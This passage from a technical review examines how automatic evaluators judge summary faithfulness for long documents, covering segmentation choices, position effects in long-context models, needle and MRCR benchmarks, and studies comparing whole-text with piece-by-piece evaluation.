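The clearest gains were MiniCheck's on government reports and scientific papers, and the largest losses were MiniCheck's on joined news articles (MultiNews) and AlignScore's on legal opinions (LegalSumm). All the collections except LegalSumm belong to the DiverSumm benchmark. Across DiverSumm's five collections, level-1 cuts raised MiniCheck's average only from 68.0% to 68.4%, because the loss on MultiNews almost cancelled the gains.

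MultiNews is a special case because each source consists of two to six articles on the same subject. The parser failed on the joined text, so Zhong and Litman parsed each article separately. The average source has only 669 words, so most of it would have fitted in one of MiniCheck's usual pieces. Cutting between articles, and then within them, probably left much smaller pieces and separated facts that a summary sentence had combined. MiniCheck's result of 44.8% is worse than guessing, which means that unfaithful summaries tended to score higher than faithful ones. The labels are also strict, since a MultiNews summary counts as faithful only if it received 5 out of 5 for consistency, according to *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*.

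The results on legal opinions are harder to explain. The same cuts lowered AlignScore's result by 14 points but raised MiniCheck's by 8, so the effect can't depend on the documents alone. Level-2 cuts reduced AlignScore's loss to 6 points and increased MiniCheck's gain to 11. Chance may explain part of this, because there are only 50 summaries. Even if half of them were faithful, a result near 70% would have a standard error of about 7 points. The error in the difference between two methods is usually smaller, since both score the same summaries, but a difference of several points could still be due to chance.

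The DiverSumm collections are also small. Zhong and Litman set aside a fifth of each for tuning, which leaves about 72 summaries in the smallest. They tested for statistical significance by resampling the summaries, and the two clearest gains were significant. But they compared eleven variants on eleven collections, and a few of those 121 comparisons would appear significant by chance.

A change in piece size may also have contributed to MiniCheck's gains. MiniCheck normally uses 500-token pieces, but the only size Zhong and Litman give for StructScore's fixed-size pieces is the 350 tokens that AlignScore uses. If they also used 350 for MiniCheck, its pieces became smaller at the same time as the boundaries moved. AlignScore's piece size stayed the same, and the new boundaries raised its result on scientific papers by only 2 points and left its result on government reports practically unchanged.

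Zhong and Litman did not find the same gain on the 45 summaries of physical science articles that Bishop and colleagues had collected for LongDocFACTScore. On these longer articles, level-1 cuts slightly lowered Kendall's tau for both evaluators, from 0.53 to 0.51 for MiniCheck and from 0.54 to 0.53 for AlignScore. On two small sets of medical articles, three of the four results improved, and the largest gain was from 0.37 to 0.44.

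### How much of the source did the larger models read?

Both larger models read the whole source. Zhong and Litman gave GPT-4o the entire document and a numbered list of all the summary's sentences, and asked for a yes or no on each. The summary's score was the share of yes answers. They ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with the developer's recommended code, which splits documents into 32,000-token pieces, and the average source in each of these collections fits easily in one piece. According to Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, a different piece size may work better for some uses.

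The table therefore compares different models as well as evaluation by pieces and whole-text evaluation. On scientific papers, the small MiniCheck with level-1 cuts beat both larger models by at least 10 points, but on meeting transcripts GPT-4o beat it by 9 points. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it gave a yes-or-no answer for each sentence, while the other evaluators returned finely graded probabilities. A three-sentence summary can have only four different shares of yes answers, so many summaries tie. GPT-4o also dates from May 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do with a whole document.

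### What happens when the evaluator sees a wider passage?

Retrieval also requires choosing how much text to include around each retrieved sentence. Mujahid and colleagues varied this amount as part of a broader stress test. They ran six evaluators within LongDocFACTScore's scheme on human-written summaries from three domains: 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 long answers based on computer science papers. The evaluators were BARTScore, AlignScore, both versions of SummaC, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and UniEval, which has a language model answer questions about a text's quality.

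Mujahid and colleagues scored each claim against each retrieved source sentence alone, then with one neighbouring sentence on each side, then with two on each side. The table gives the mean scores for these snippets of one, three and five sentences.

| Evaluator | Legal judgments | Science fiction | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36, 0.52, 0.64 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.24 | 0.15, 0.21, 0.27 |
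| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.47, 0.53, 0.60 | 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.15 |
| SummaC (simpler version) | 0.36, 0.38, 0.39 | 0.11, 0.13, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.18, 0.20 |

Wider snippets raised most scores, especially for legal judgments, where an argument often runs over several sentences. SummaC's scores changed little, probably because its entailment model was trained mainly on short texts. If the human-written summaries are mostly faithful, the higher scores are closer to the truth. But Mujahid and colleagues included no summaries known to be unfaithful, so wider snippets might have raised the scores of false claims just as much. The experiment therefore doesn't show that more context makes evaluators more accurate.

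The same limitation applies to an even larger difference in their results. In the study's tests of edited summaries, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B apparently read the full document, as its large context window allows. Its mean score for unedited legal summaries was 0.84, compared with 0.60 with five-sentence snippets. For science fiction, it was 0.56, compared with 0.19. Much of the support for these summaries may therefore lie outside the retrieved snippets.

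Human labels are available for a related question, whether every claim should get the same amount of evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that INFUSE, which chooses the number of evidence sentences separately for each claim, worked better than versions using any fixed number they tried. On MultiNews, it also scored higher than Schuster and colleagues' method, which uses a fixed number, with an area under the ROC curve of 53.2% compared with 46.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this collection to repetition, because copies of the same fact from different articles can use up a fixed number of evidence sentences.

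### Scores that change when the meaning does not

The rest of the stress test checked whether an evaluator gives the same score to two summaries with the same meaning. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit each summary in seven ways.

- Paraphrase it.
- Simplify its sentences.
- Replace words with synonyms.
- Use a less varied vocabulary.
- Make it more concise.
- Restate it with logically equivalent negations.
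- Insert an unrelated sentence from the source.

Legal text produced the largest changes. Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's mean score on legal text from 0.52 to 0.38, and making the summary more concise lowered it to 0.42. The scores of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and UniEval barely changed under most edits. Answers based on several computer science papers had the most stable scores, perhaps because the papers repeat one another, so an evaluator that misses a point in one can find it in another.

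Negation sharply lowered the scores from both of the steadier evaluators. On legal summaries, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B fell from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval from 0.82 to 0.39. Mujahid and colleagues count this as a weakness, but many of the negations did change the meaning. In their example, the edit turns the claim that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into the claim that they do not. A separate entailment model found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Some of the drop in scores was therefore probably correct.

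### Claims that resemble the whole document

The fall in evaluators' scores for broad claims, mentioned earlier, rests on a simple measure of similarity. For a claim *s* and a source of *n* sentences, Mujahid and colleagues computed

similarity = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*i* = 1 to *n*</sub> cos(*e*<sub>*s*</sub>, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *e*<sub>*s*</sub> and *e*<sub>*i*</sub> are the embeddings of the claim and of source sentence *i*, and the cosine measures how close they are. They then grouped the claims by similarity and averaged the evaluators' scores within each group. The fall was steepest in legal judgments and milder in science fiction. AlignScore and BARTScore fell sharply, while UniEval and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were steadier.

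Suppose a summary of the council's report states that the repair ran into trouble and cost more than planned. This claim resembles almost every sentence about the work, but no single sentence proves it. To check it, an evaluator needs the sentences about the original budget, the rot and the cost of the new beams. Retrieval might find all three, but, as with claim B, the evaluator would never see them together. Wider snippets help only if the missing facts are next to a sentence that retrieval has already found.

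Similarity is an indirect measure of how scattered the evidence is. A vague sentence can resemble a whole document simply because it is vague.

### Is there a general rule about boundaries?

Choosing better places to cut can help only when the evidence for a claim is close enough together to fit in one piece. Zhang and colleagues estimated from shared words that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the collection, combine several source sentences. In 64% of those cases in GovReport and 71% in ChemSumm, the source sentences were spread over 15 sentences or more. A piece of 350 words holds about 12 sentences from GovReport or 14 from ChemSumm, so it can't contain all the evidence for these claims.

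The best way to cut also depends on the model that scores the pieces. In *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) compared single source sentences with whole news articles of up to 500 tokens. Using whole articles raised average balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 76.4% with one entailment model, but lowered it by 12 and 16 points with two others. AlignScore and MiniCheck differed in a similar way on the legal opinions.

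Glover and colleagues also found that a mistake in splitting can improve a result. In one of their datasets, many documents lacked a space after the full stop, so a common text-splitting program missed these sentence boundaries and treated a passage of four sentences as one. With these accidentally long pieces, the evaluator's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.39 with human scores, the highest in the study, compared with 0.35 for correct splitting. Correct splitting gave a slightly higher Spearman correlation.

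An experiment to isolate the value of discourse boundaries would have to keep the number and size of the pieces the same and move only the cuts. Zhong and Litman did not make that comparison. The closest evidence comes from a question-answering paper, *Beyond Chunking* (2025), in which retrieval with a discourse tree beat a variant called Bisection by 0.5 to 1 point of F1, a measure of how well the retrieved text matches the evidence. If Bisection only halves the text repeatedly, as its name suggests, most of the benefit of a tree doesn't require discourse analysis.

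*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a larger comparison of ways to cut text for retrieval, found bigger differences. It scored 20 set-ups on how well they ranked relevant passages, with 1 as a perfect score. Pieces that followed the document's layout scored highest, at 0.475, and pieces cut by similarity of meaning scored lowest, at 0.349. This favors headings and sections as boundaries, though finding a relevant passage is only the first step in judging a claim.

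The evidence does not support a general rule that discourse boundaries are better than fixed-size pieces, and the findings for particular types of document rest on little data. For long government reports and scientific papers, cutting at top-level discourse boundaries is worth trying with a small evaluator such as MiniCheck, although it did not help on a second set of papers. For short news articles joined into one source, the same cuts made MiniCheck perform much worse. For legal opinions, whether the cuts helped or hurt depended on the evaluator. Anyone choosing boundaries would therefore need to test them on labeled summaries of similar documents, with the evaluator they intend to use.

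## Do language models still lose information in long inputs?

Giving an evaluator the whole document avoids having to decide where to split it, but this works only if the model uses every part of a long input. In 2023, models often missed passages in the middle. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find a requested passage in an input of up to a million tokens almost every time. Models are less reliable at combining many passages or detecting that something is missing, and checking a summary can require both.

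### Accuracy by position in 2023

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how much the position of a passage matters. They gave a model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. For the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, for example, one of them was about Maria Goeppert Mayer, a later winner. They then moved the passage with the answer to different places and left everything else unchanged.

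The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages. The last two columns give the percentage for the same questions, first with no passages, when the model had to answer from memory, and then with only the right passage.

| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
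| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored high when the answer was near the start or end of the input and low when it was in the middle. With the answer in tenth place, the model scored worse than when it answered from memory. The other models followed this pattern less closely. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points, and LongChat-13B's barely rose again when the answer was near the end.

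For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B, the presence of other passages affected scores far more than the position of the answer did. Even with the answer in the best position, MPT-30B scored 26 points lower than when it received only the passage containing the answer. Showing these models one passage at a time would have avoided both problems, provided that something else picked the right passage.

The inputs were short by today's standards, with twenty passages coming to about 2,900 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A version of the model with a context window four times as large gave almost identical results, so the larger window did not help it use the text.

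In a second test, Liu and colleagues used a list of paired random identifiers instead of natural language, and the model had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect even with 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens. The larger-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list. The same model got every answer right when the prompt gave the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. Repeating the question this way barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages, where the model had to choose among several plausible texts.

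### Longer inputs and harder tasks

Developers' most widely adopted test is the needle in a haystack, in which a model must find one sentence hidden in unrelated essays. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared this test with seven kinds of more demanding task, using 59 models and inputs of about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the longest length, most models either found the needle every time or almost never did, so the test could not separate good models from very good ones. Across 35 models, the rank correlation between needle scores and scores on any kind of realistic task was at most 0.8.

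The table shows how two models' scores changed between the shortest and longest inputs. GPT-4o is the version of August 2024.

| Task | GPT-4o, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-70B, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Find the needle | 100 to 100 | 100 to 100 |
| Answer questions from retrieved passages | 73.9 to 70.2 | 74.0 to 56.2 |
| Answer and cite the supporting passages | 45.4 to 44.3 | 44.3 to 7.5 |
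| Rank passages by relevance | 86.9 to 50.0 | 83.5 to 24.5 |

Both models scored perfectly on needle tests at every length, but Llama lost most of its ability to cite its evidence. Both struggled with ranking, probably because it requires comparing many passages with one another. A needle score can also understate a model's ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro's needle score fell from 96.8 to 36.2, while its accuracy on questions about retrieved passages fell only from 73.6 to 71.1.

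Scores on some tasks rose with input length. Yen and colleagues cut novels off at the chosen input size, so a longer input contained more of the book. GPT-4o's score for summarizing novels rose from 13.6 at 8,000 tokens to 32.9 at 128,000, so the benefit of seeing more of the story outweighed any difficulty the model had with the longer text.

### When the answer needs two passages

Checking claim B in the library example, that the library stayed shut for just over six months, requires two dates from different parts of the report. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) tested questions of this kind. The researchers gave models 20 short documents, two to four of which each held one piece of the answer, and varied where those pieces appeared. These are GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on two-step questions from a collection called MuSiQue.

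| Documents next to each other | Accuracy | Documents apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 56.2% | 1 and 5 | 53.8% |
| 5 and 6 | 43.5% | 5 and 10 | 40.9% |
| 10 and 11 | 41.2% | 10 and 15 | 38.2% |
| 15 and 16 | 43.9% | 15 and 20 | 45.2% |
| 19 and 20 | 52.7% | | |

Position again had the largest effect, a 15-point difference between the first pair of documents and the middle pair. Distance had a smaller effect. The model scored 3 to 6 points lower with documents 10 and 15 than with neighboring documents at either position. The size of both effects depended on the questions. On four-step questions from another collection, accuracy stayed between 88% and 92% in every arrangement.

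Asking the model to reason step by step raised most scores on the MuSiQue questions but did not remove the dip in the middle. Replacing each document with a short summary flattened the curve, but accuracy fell to between 32% and 41%, presumably because the summaries left out facts needed to answer the questions. Segmentation would have kept every fact but separated the two documents.

Baker and colleagues kept the input length fixed. They describe concurrent work by Levy and colleagues (2024), who lengthened the input and found that models reasoned less accurately as it grew. That study used true-or-false questions that required comparing two facts.

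### Why the middle?

People recall the first and last items of a list best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Liu and colleagues were surprised to see this effect in language models, because attention can in principle reach any token equally well. Researchers have looked for causes in attention patterns, in how models represent position, and in the training data.

In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes each passage without using later passages or a question at the end. Some older models, called encoder-decoders, let each input token draw on the tokens after it as well. Flan-UL2, one such model, had a difference of only 1.9 points between its best and worst positions on inputs within its training length of 2,048 tokens. On longer inputs, it showed the U-shaped curve too. Drawing on tokens in both directions may help,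 but Flan-UL2 differs from the other models in many ways, so the comparison is loose.

Position encoding is how a model represents the order of tokens. MPT-30B uses ALiBi, which reduces attention between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. This could explain why information at the end of the input, next to the question, has an advantage, but not why information at the beginning does. LongChat-13B uses a different scheme and also had strong position effects. Liu and colleagues did not vary the encoding on its own, so their results can't separate its effect from other effects.

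Stretching an encoding past the lengths used in training can cause a more general failure. Yen and colleagues report that Qwen2-57B, which relies on such stretching, found every needle at 32,000 tokens but only 36% at 128,000. A smaller Qwen2 model that uses the same stretching still found every needle at 128,000.

In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) suspect that models miss information in the middle of long inputs because of their training data. When a model learns to predict the next word, nearby words usually help most, which favors the end of the input. In later training, the general instructions on how to behave usually come first. The model may therefore learn that important information is at the beginning or the end.

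Liu and colleagues had already found that later training can't be the whole cause. MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve even before instruction training, with a gap of nearly 10 points between the best and worst positions. After that training, the gap was about 4 points. The smallest Llama-2 model did better only with information at the end of the input, while the two larger ones did better with information at either end.

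### Training the effect away

If the training data caused the problem, different data should reduce it. An and colleagues tested this by building about 1.4 million long training examples.

1. They cut news texts into segments of 128 tokens.
2. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a question and answer based on one segment, or on two or more segments of the same text.
3. They mixed those segments at random with unrelated ones to make an input of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

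The answer could therefore be anywhere in the input. An and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on these examples and some shorter ones, and called the result FILM-7B.

They compared the models on three lookup tasks with inputs of about 32,000 tokens. Averaged over the tasks, Mistral-7B scored 47.3, with a gap of 56.2 points between its best and worst positions. FILM-7B scored 85.9, with a gap of 13.9. GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model in general, scored 79.0, with a gap of 32.1. Mistral-7B and FILM-7B differ only in their training, so this is good evidence that training can largely correct the effect. It is weaker evidence that training data caused the effect, because training might also compensate for a bias in the architecture.

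The gains carried over to some realistic tasks. FILM-7B averaged 39.9 on nine such tasks, compared with 30.6 for Mistral-7B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the score rose from 42.4 to 62.1. On the three summarization tasks, it rose by half a point or less. However, An and colleagues scored summaries by word overlap, a measure that barely changed in Yen and colleagues' tests even when summaries clearly improved.

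An and colleagues also explain why near-perfect needle scores can mislead. In the usual needle test, the question asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco, and the hidden sentence begins with almost the same words, followed by the answer. The model only has to find the matching words and copy what comes next. In two of their three tasks, some or all of the requested text comes before the words in the question. Mistral-7B scored only 20.3 when it had to name the function that contained a given line of code.

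### Eight needles in a million tokens

Developers now report results on a harder test, OpenAI's MRCR. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the same request occurs several times, and it must reproduce the response to one particular occurrence. In the eight-needle version, for example, a user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times, with many other requests in between, and the model might have to repeat the sixth poem. The model therefore has to keep track of the order of the poems as well as find them.

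The next table shows scores on the second version of this test. The first three come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of scores published that March, and OpenAI reported the last two in September.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% (at 1 million) |
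| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

In March, three models with the same nominal context window of a million tokens differed by more than 50 points, so window size was a poor indicator of how well a model could use that many tokens. By September, OpenAI's best score on the longest inputs had risen from 36.6% to 96.3%.

A score of 100% rules out a position effect on this task, but an average of 96.3% could still include a region with much lower scores. If all the losses fell in the middle fifth of the input, the score there would be about 82%, which is still far better than most models scored over the whole input in March.

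OpenAI's figures are the highest scores across reasoning-effort settings, which control how long the model works before it answers, so a lower setting might score worse. The comparison has no MRCR scores for models from Anthropic or Google and does not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. It therefore shows that one model has nearly solved this test, but not how many other current models have.

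### Following links through the whole input

GraphWalks requires the model to combine what it finds. The prompt describes a large network of linked points, called nodes, which have random strings for names. In the "parents" task, the model must list every node that links to a given node. In the "breadth-first search" task, it must list every node exactly a given number of steps from a starting node. The score, F1, combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model listed. These results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

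| Task and input size | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

The parents task resembles checking claim C, that rot is the only cause of delay the council reports. Any part of the input might contain another link, so the model has to consider all of it. Claude Mythos 5 did this almost perfectly, even with a million tokens. Some nodes have no parents, and Anthropic gives full credit for an empty list, so the task also tests, in a simple form, whether the model notices that something is absent.

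Breadth-first search is harder because errors carry forward. A model that misses a link at the first step also misses everything reachable only through it. All three models lost accuracy at the larger size, but length may not be the only reason, since a longer input also describes a larger network. Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI and corrected an ambiguity in the scoring of its own models, so the two companies' scores are not exactly comparable.

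Models can solve GraphWalks by matching identical strings, but checking a summary usually means matching reworded text to its source. To check claim B, for example, an evaluator has to connect "just over six months" with 3 March and 10 September. Benchmarks such as NoLiMa (2025) test this with questions about a planted fact that use different words from the text.

### How placement and instructions affect weaker models

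Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested whether models could find facts in ordinary prose and draw inferences from them. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into shortened versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*. Each quiz had 30 questions about facts in the text, conclusions that follow from them, and things the text never mentions. The four models were small or inexpensive, the kind companies use to process documents in bulk.

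The next table gives the percentage of correct answers when the text filled each model's context window. The first number in each cell is for a standard prompt, and the second is for a stricter one with instructions to answer "not mentioned" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and not to make anything up.

| Model and input size | Stated facts | Inferences | Absent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
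| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 million tokens | 99, 97 | 98, 99 | 86, 86 |
| GPT-5 mini, 272,000 | 89, 72 | 88, 68 | 73, 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175,000 | 68, 67 | 48, 48 | 78, 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 128,000 | 99, 97 | 92, 94 | 84, 87 |

The choice of model mattered more than the length of the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the longest input and had almost no trouble with stated facts or inferences, wherever they were. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, falling to nearly 50% on inferences in the middle of the text. Gemini and DeepSeek did worst on questions about facts absent from the text.

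With GPT-5 mini, the stricter prompt reduced invented answers, but the model also marked many facts as absent when they were in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax". They point out that a model that answered "not mentioned" every time would get a perfect score on absent facts.

An evaluator can make the same mistake and reject faithful claims. *Averaging Bias* uses a prompt that tells the model to label doubtful cases unfaithful, which could push a model like GPT-5 mini to reject faithful claims when documents are long. The stricter prompt had little effect on the other three models, so the wording needs testing with each model.

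Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also placed ten facts in the text in nine patterns. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini found all ten when most were near the beginning and end, but none when they clustered around the middle. They attribute such failures to the effort of tracking scattered facts, but the facts the model missed here were close together, so an ordinary position effect is a simpler explanation.

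Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue against that explanation by noting that Claude Haiku 4.5 got at most 20% of the inferences right even when the facts were at the two ends. But this model was weak at inference anyway, and each pattern had only one quiz per prompt. The probability they calculate for a chance result, about 1 in 100,000, assumes that the ten answers in a quiz are independent, but a single lapse in reading the text could have affected all ten.

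### When there is nothing to find

A needle test always includes the passage the model has to find. This makes it similar to checking a faithful claim, which an evaluator will wrongly reject if it misses the evidence. It is also similar to checking a contradiction such as claim D. A claim that needs several passages, such as claim B, gives the model more chances to miss one.

There is no passage to find for claim F, that visitors complained about the closure, so a model could score 100% on MRCR and still accept the claim. Needle scores are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on unsupported claims, which is a large part of what balanced accuracy measures.

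Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured something closer to this ability. Roig filled a database with invented facts, generated documents from it with templates, and asked 35 open-weight models questions about them. Some questions were about people or things that appear in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out, so any specific answer would be made up. The table gives the percentage of these questions that some of the models answered anyway, at the setting that produced the fewest made-up answers. A dash means Roig did not test the model at that length.

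| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7 | 53.9 | – |

Models usually invented answers more often when inputs were longer. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of 26 models and fell for 7. From 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, it rose for 9 of 11. Roig emphasizes that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the 11 models tested at that length did not include GLM 4.5, which had invented the fewest answers at the shorter lengths.

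Models that were good at finding facts were not always good at noticing when facts were absent. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions about absent facts. The models tested are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so these rates are probably out of date, but the gap is still a reason not to infer one ability from the other.

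Answering a question also differs from judging a claim. A question such as "What did visitors complain about?" implies that they complained and encourages the model to supply an answer. An evaluator only has to accept or reject a finished claim, which may make rejection easier. But an unsupported claim in a summary usually concerns people and events that the source does discuss, so the evaluator has many related passages to mistake for evidence. By contrast, some of Roig's questions were about things that the documents never mentioned.

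In a more direct test, the tester would give the model a long document and a claim that the document supports, ask for a verdict, then delete the supporting passage and ask again. The tester would repeat this with the passage in different positions and with documents of different lengths. The developers of MiniCheck made training examples in much this way, but from short documents. With a long document, the tester would also have to make sure that no other passage supports the claim.

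## Do evaluators that read the whole document agree better with human judges?

To find out whether an evaluator gives better verdicts on summaries when it reads the whole source, researchers have to run it twice on the same summaries, once with the full source and once with pieces, and compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. Needle tests don't provide this comparison.

Few studies have compared evaluators that read the whole document with evaluators that read it in pieces. In the main published comparison, GPT-4o agreed slightly better with human judges when it read the whole text, but chance could easily explain the difference. In a second study, a smaller evaluator also agreed better with human judges when it read the whole text, and the difference was clearer. Both studies used documents averaging at most a few thousand words, and neither used a model from 2026.

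### Eight datasets and two ways of reading

Wan and colleagues gathered 1,020 human-labeled summaries from eight datasets into a benchmark called LongFormFact. The pieces in the table are separate articles or the sections of a paper.

| Dataset | Summaries | Words per source | Pieces per source | Models that wrote the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews, joined news articles | 90 | 767 | 3.4 | GPT-3.5, UniSumm, PEGASUS |
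| QMSum, meeting transcripts | 90 | 1,253 | 1 | GPT-3.5, UniSumm, PEGASUS |
| GovReport, government reports | 147 | 2,353 | 1 | PEGASUS, BART |
| PubMed, medical papers | 40 | 3,299 | 6.9 | Two versions of BART |
| arXiv, scientific papers | 146 | 4,806 | 5.6 | PEGASUS, BART |
| SQuALITY, short stories | 40 | 5,946 | 1 | Two versions of BART |
| ChemSumm, chemistry papers | 90 | 5,975 | 15.4 | LongT5, PRIMERA |
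| DiverseSumm, news articles on one event | 377 | 7,644 | 10.0 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Vicuna, LongChat |

DiverseSumm is easy to confuse with DiverSumm, the benchmark that Zhong and Litman used to test StructScore. DiverSumm's five collections also appear here under their own names.

GPT-4o judged whether a text stated or implied each summary sentence, one sentence at a time, and gave a short reason. In the first condition, the text was the entire source. In the second, GPT-4o judged the sentence against each article or section separately, and the sentence counted as supported if any one of them supported it. SummaC and MiniCheck use this same maximum rule. In both conditions, Wan and colleagues averaged the verdicts over the summary's sentences and turned the average into a verdict on the summary. The table gives GPT-4o's balanced accuracy.

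| Dataset | Whole text | Separate pieces, maximum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | 52.2% | 60.0% | −7.8 |
| QMSum | 64.3% | 60.7% | +3.6 |
| GovReport | 61.6% | 60.0% | +1.6 |
| PubMed | 80.1% | 76.0% | +4.1 |
| arXiv | 57.6% | 55.6% | +2.0 |
| SQuALITY | 76.7% | 80.6% | −3.9 |
| ChemSumm | 63.4% | 60.6% | +2.8 |
| DiverseSumm | 57.4% | 53.0% | +4.4 |
| **Average** | **64.1%** | **63.3%** | **+0.8** |

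Wan and colleagues report an average gap of only 0.3 points in their text, but the figures in their table differ by 0.8 points. Either gap is tiny compared with how far both averages fall short of what a reliable evaluator would score, given that guessing gives 50%.

### Could chance explain the gap?

Chance could plausibly explain both the 7.8-point difference on MultiNews and the 4.4-point difference on DiverseSumm, if half the summaries in each dataset are faithful and the two conditions lead to different verdicts on 20% of them. A difference usually has to reach about twice its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The standard error of the difference in balanced accuracy is about √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of summaries with different verdicts and *n* is the number of summaries. This is 4.7 points for a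 dataset of 90 summaries and 2.3 points for the 377 in DiverseSumm. Both differences are therefore less than twice their standard error, though only slightly for DiverseSumm.

Under the same assumptions, the standard error of the average over all eight datasets is between 1.3 and 1.8 points. The range is due to PubMed and SQuALITY, where Wan and colleagues seem to have scored individual sentences instead of whole summaries. That would give each of these datasets several hundred items, but sentences from the same summary are not independent. Estimating the standard error from the spread of the eight differences gives 1.5 points, without any assumption about *d*.

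A gap of 0.8 points is no evidence that either condition is better. If the two conditions give different verdicts on 20% of summaries, a study would need about 12,500 summaries for a 0.8-point gap to be twice its standard error.

The sources in QMSum, GovReport and SQuALITY have only one piece each, so GPT-4o should have read the same text in the whole-text and separate-piece conditions. Its balanced accuracy still differed by 1.6 to 3.9 points. GPT-4o may have answered the same prompts differently on different runs, or the set-ups may have differed in some other way. On the five datasets whose sources have more than one piece, its balanced accuracy averaged 62.1% with the whole text and 61.0% with separate pieces.

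MultiNews, which has the shortest sources of the eight datasets, has a large influence on the result. Without it, reading the whole text would lead by 2.1 points across the other seven.

### The same comparison with other evaluators

Wan and colleagues also ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They report that MiniCheck averaged 59.6% with its own fixed-size pieces and 63.3% with pieces split at natural boundaries. They take this as a sign that an evaluator should be given only the relevant context.

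However, the 59.6% for fixed-size pieces is based on the highest sentence score in each summary, while the 63.3% is based on the mean. When both use the mean, the result for fixed-size pieces is 62.3%, and the gap shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.0.

The fixed-size pieces were probably whole sources here too. This version of MiniCheck splits its input every 32,000 tokens by default, and the average source in each of the eight datasets is far shorter than that. If Wan and colleagues kept the default, they compared whole sources with separate documents. The next table is based on that assumption and gives average balanced accuracy over the eight datasets, with two rules for combining the results for a summary's sentences.

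| Evaluator | Rule over the summary | Whole text | Separate pieces, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
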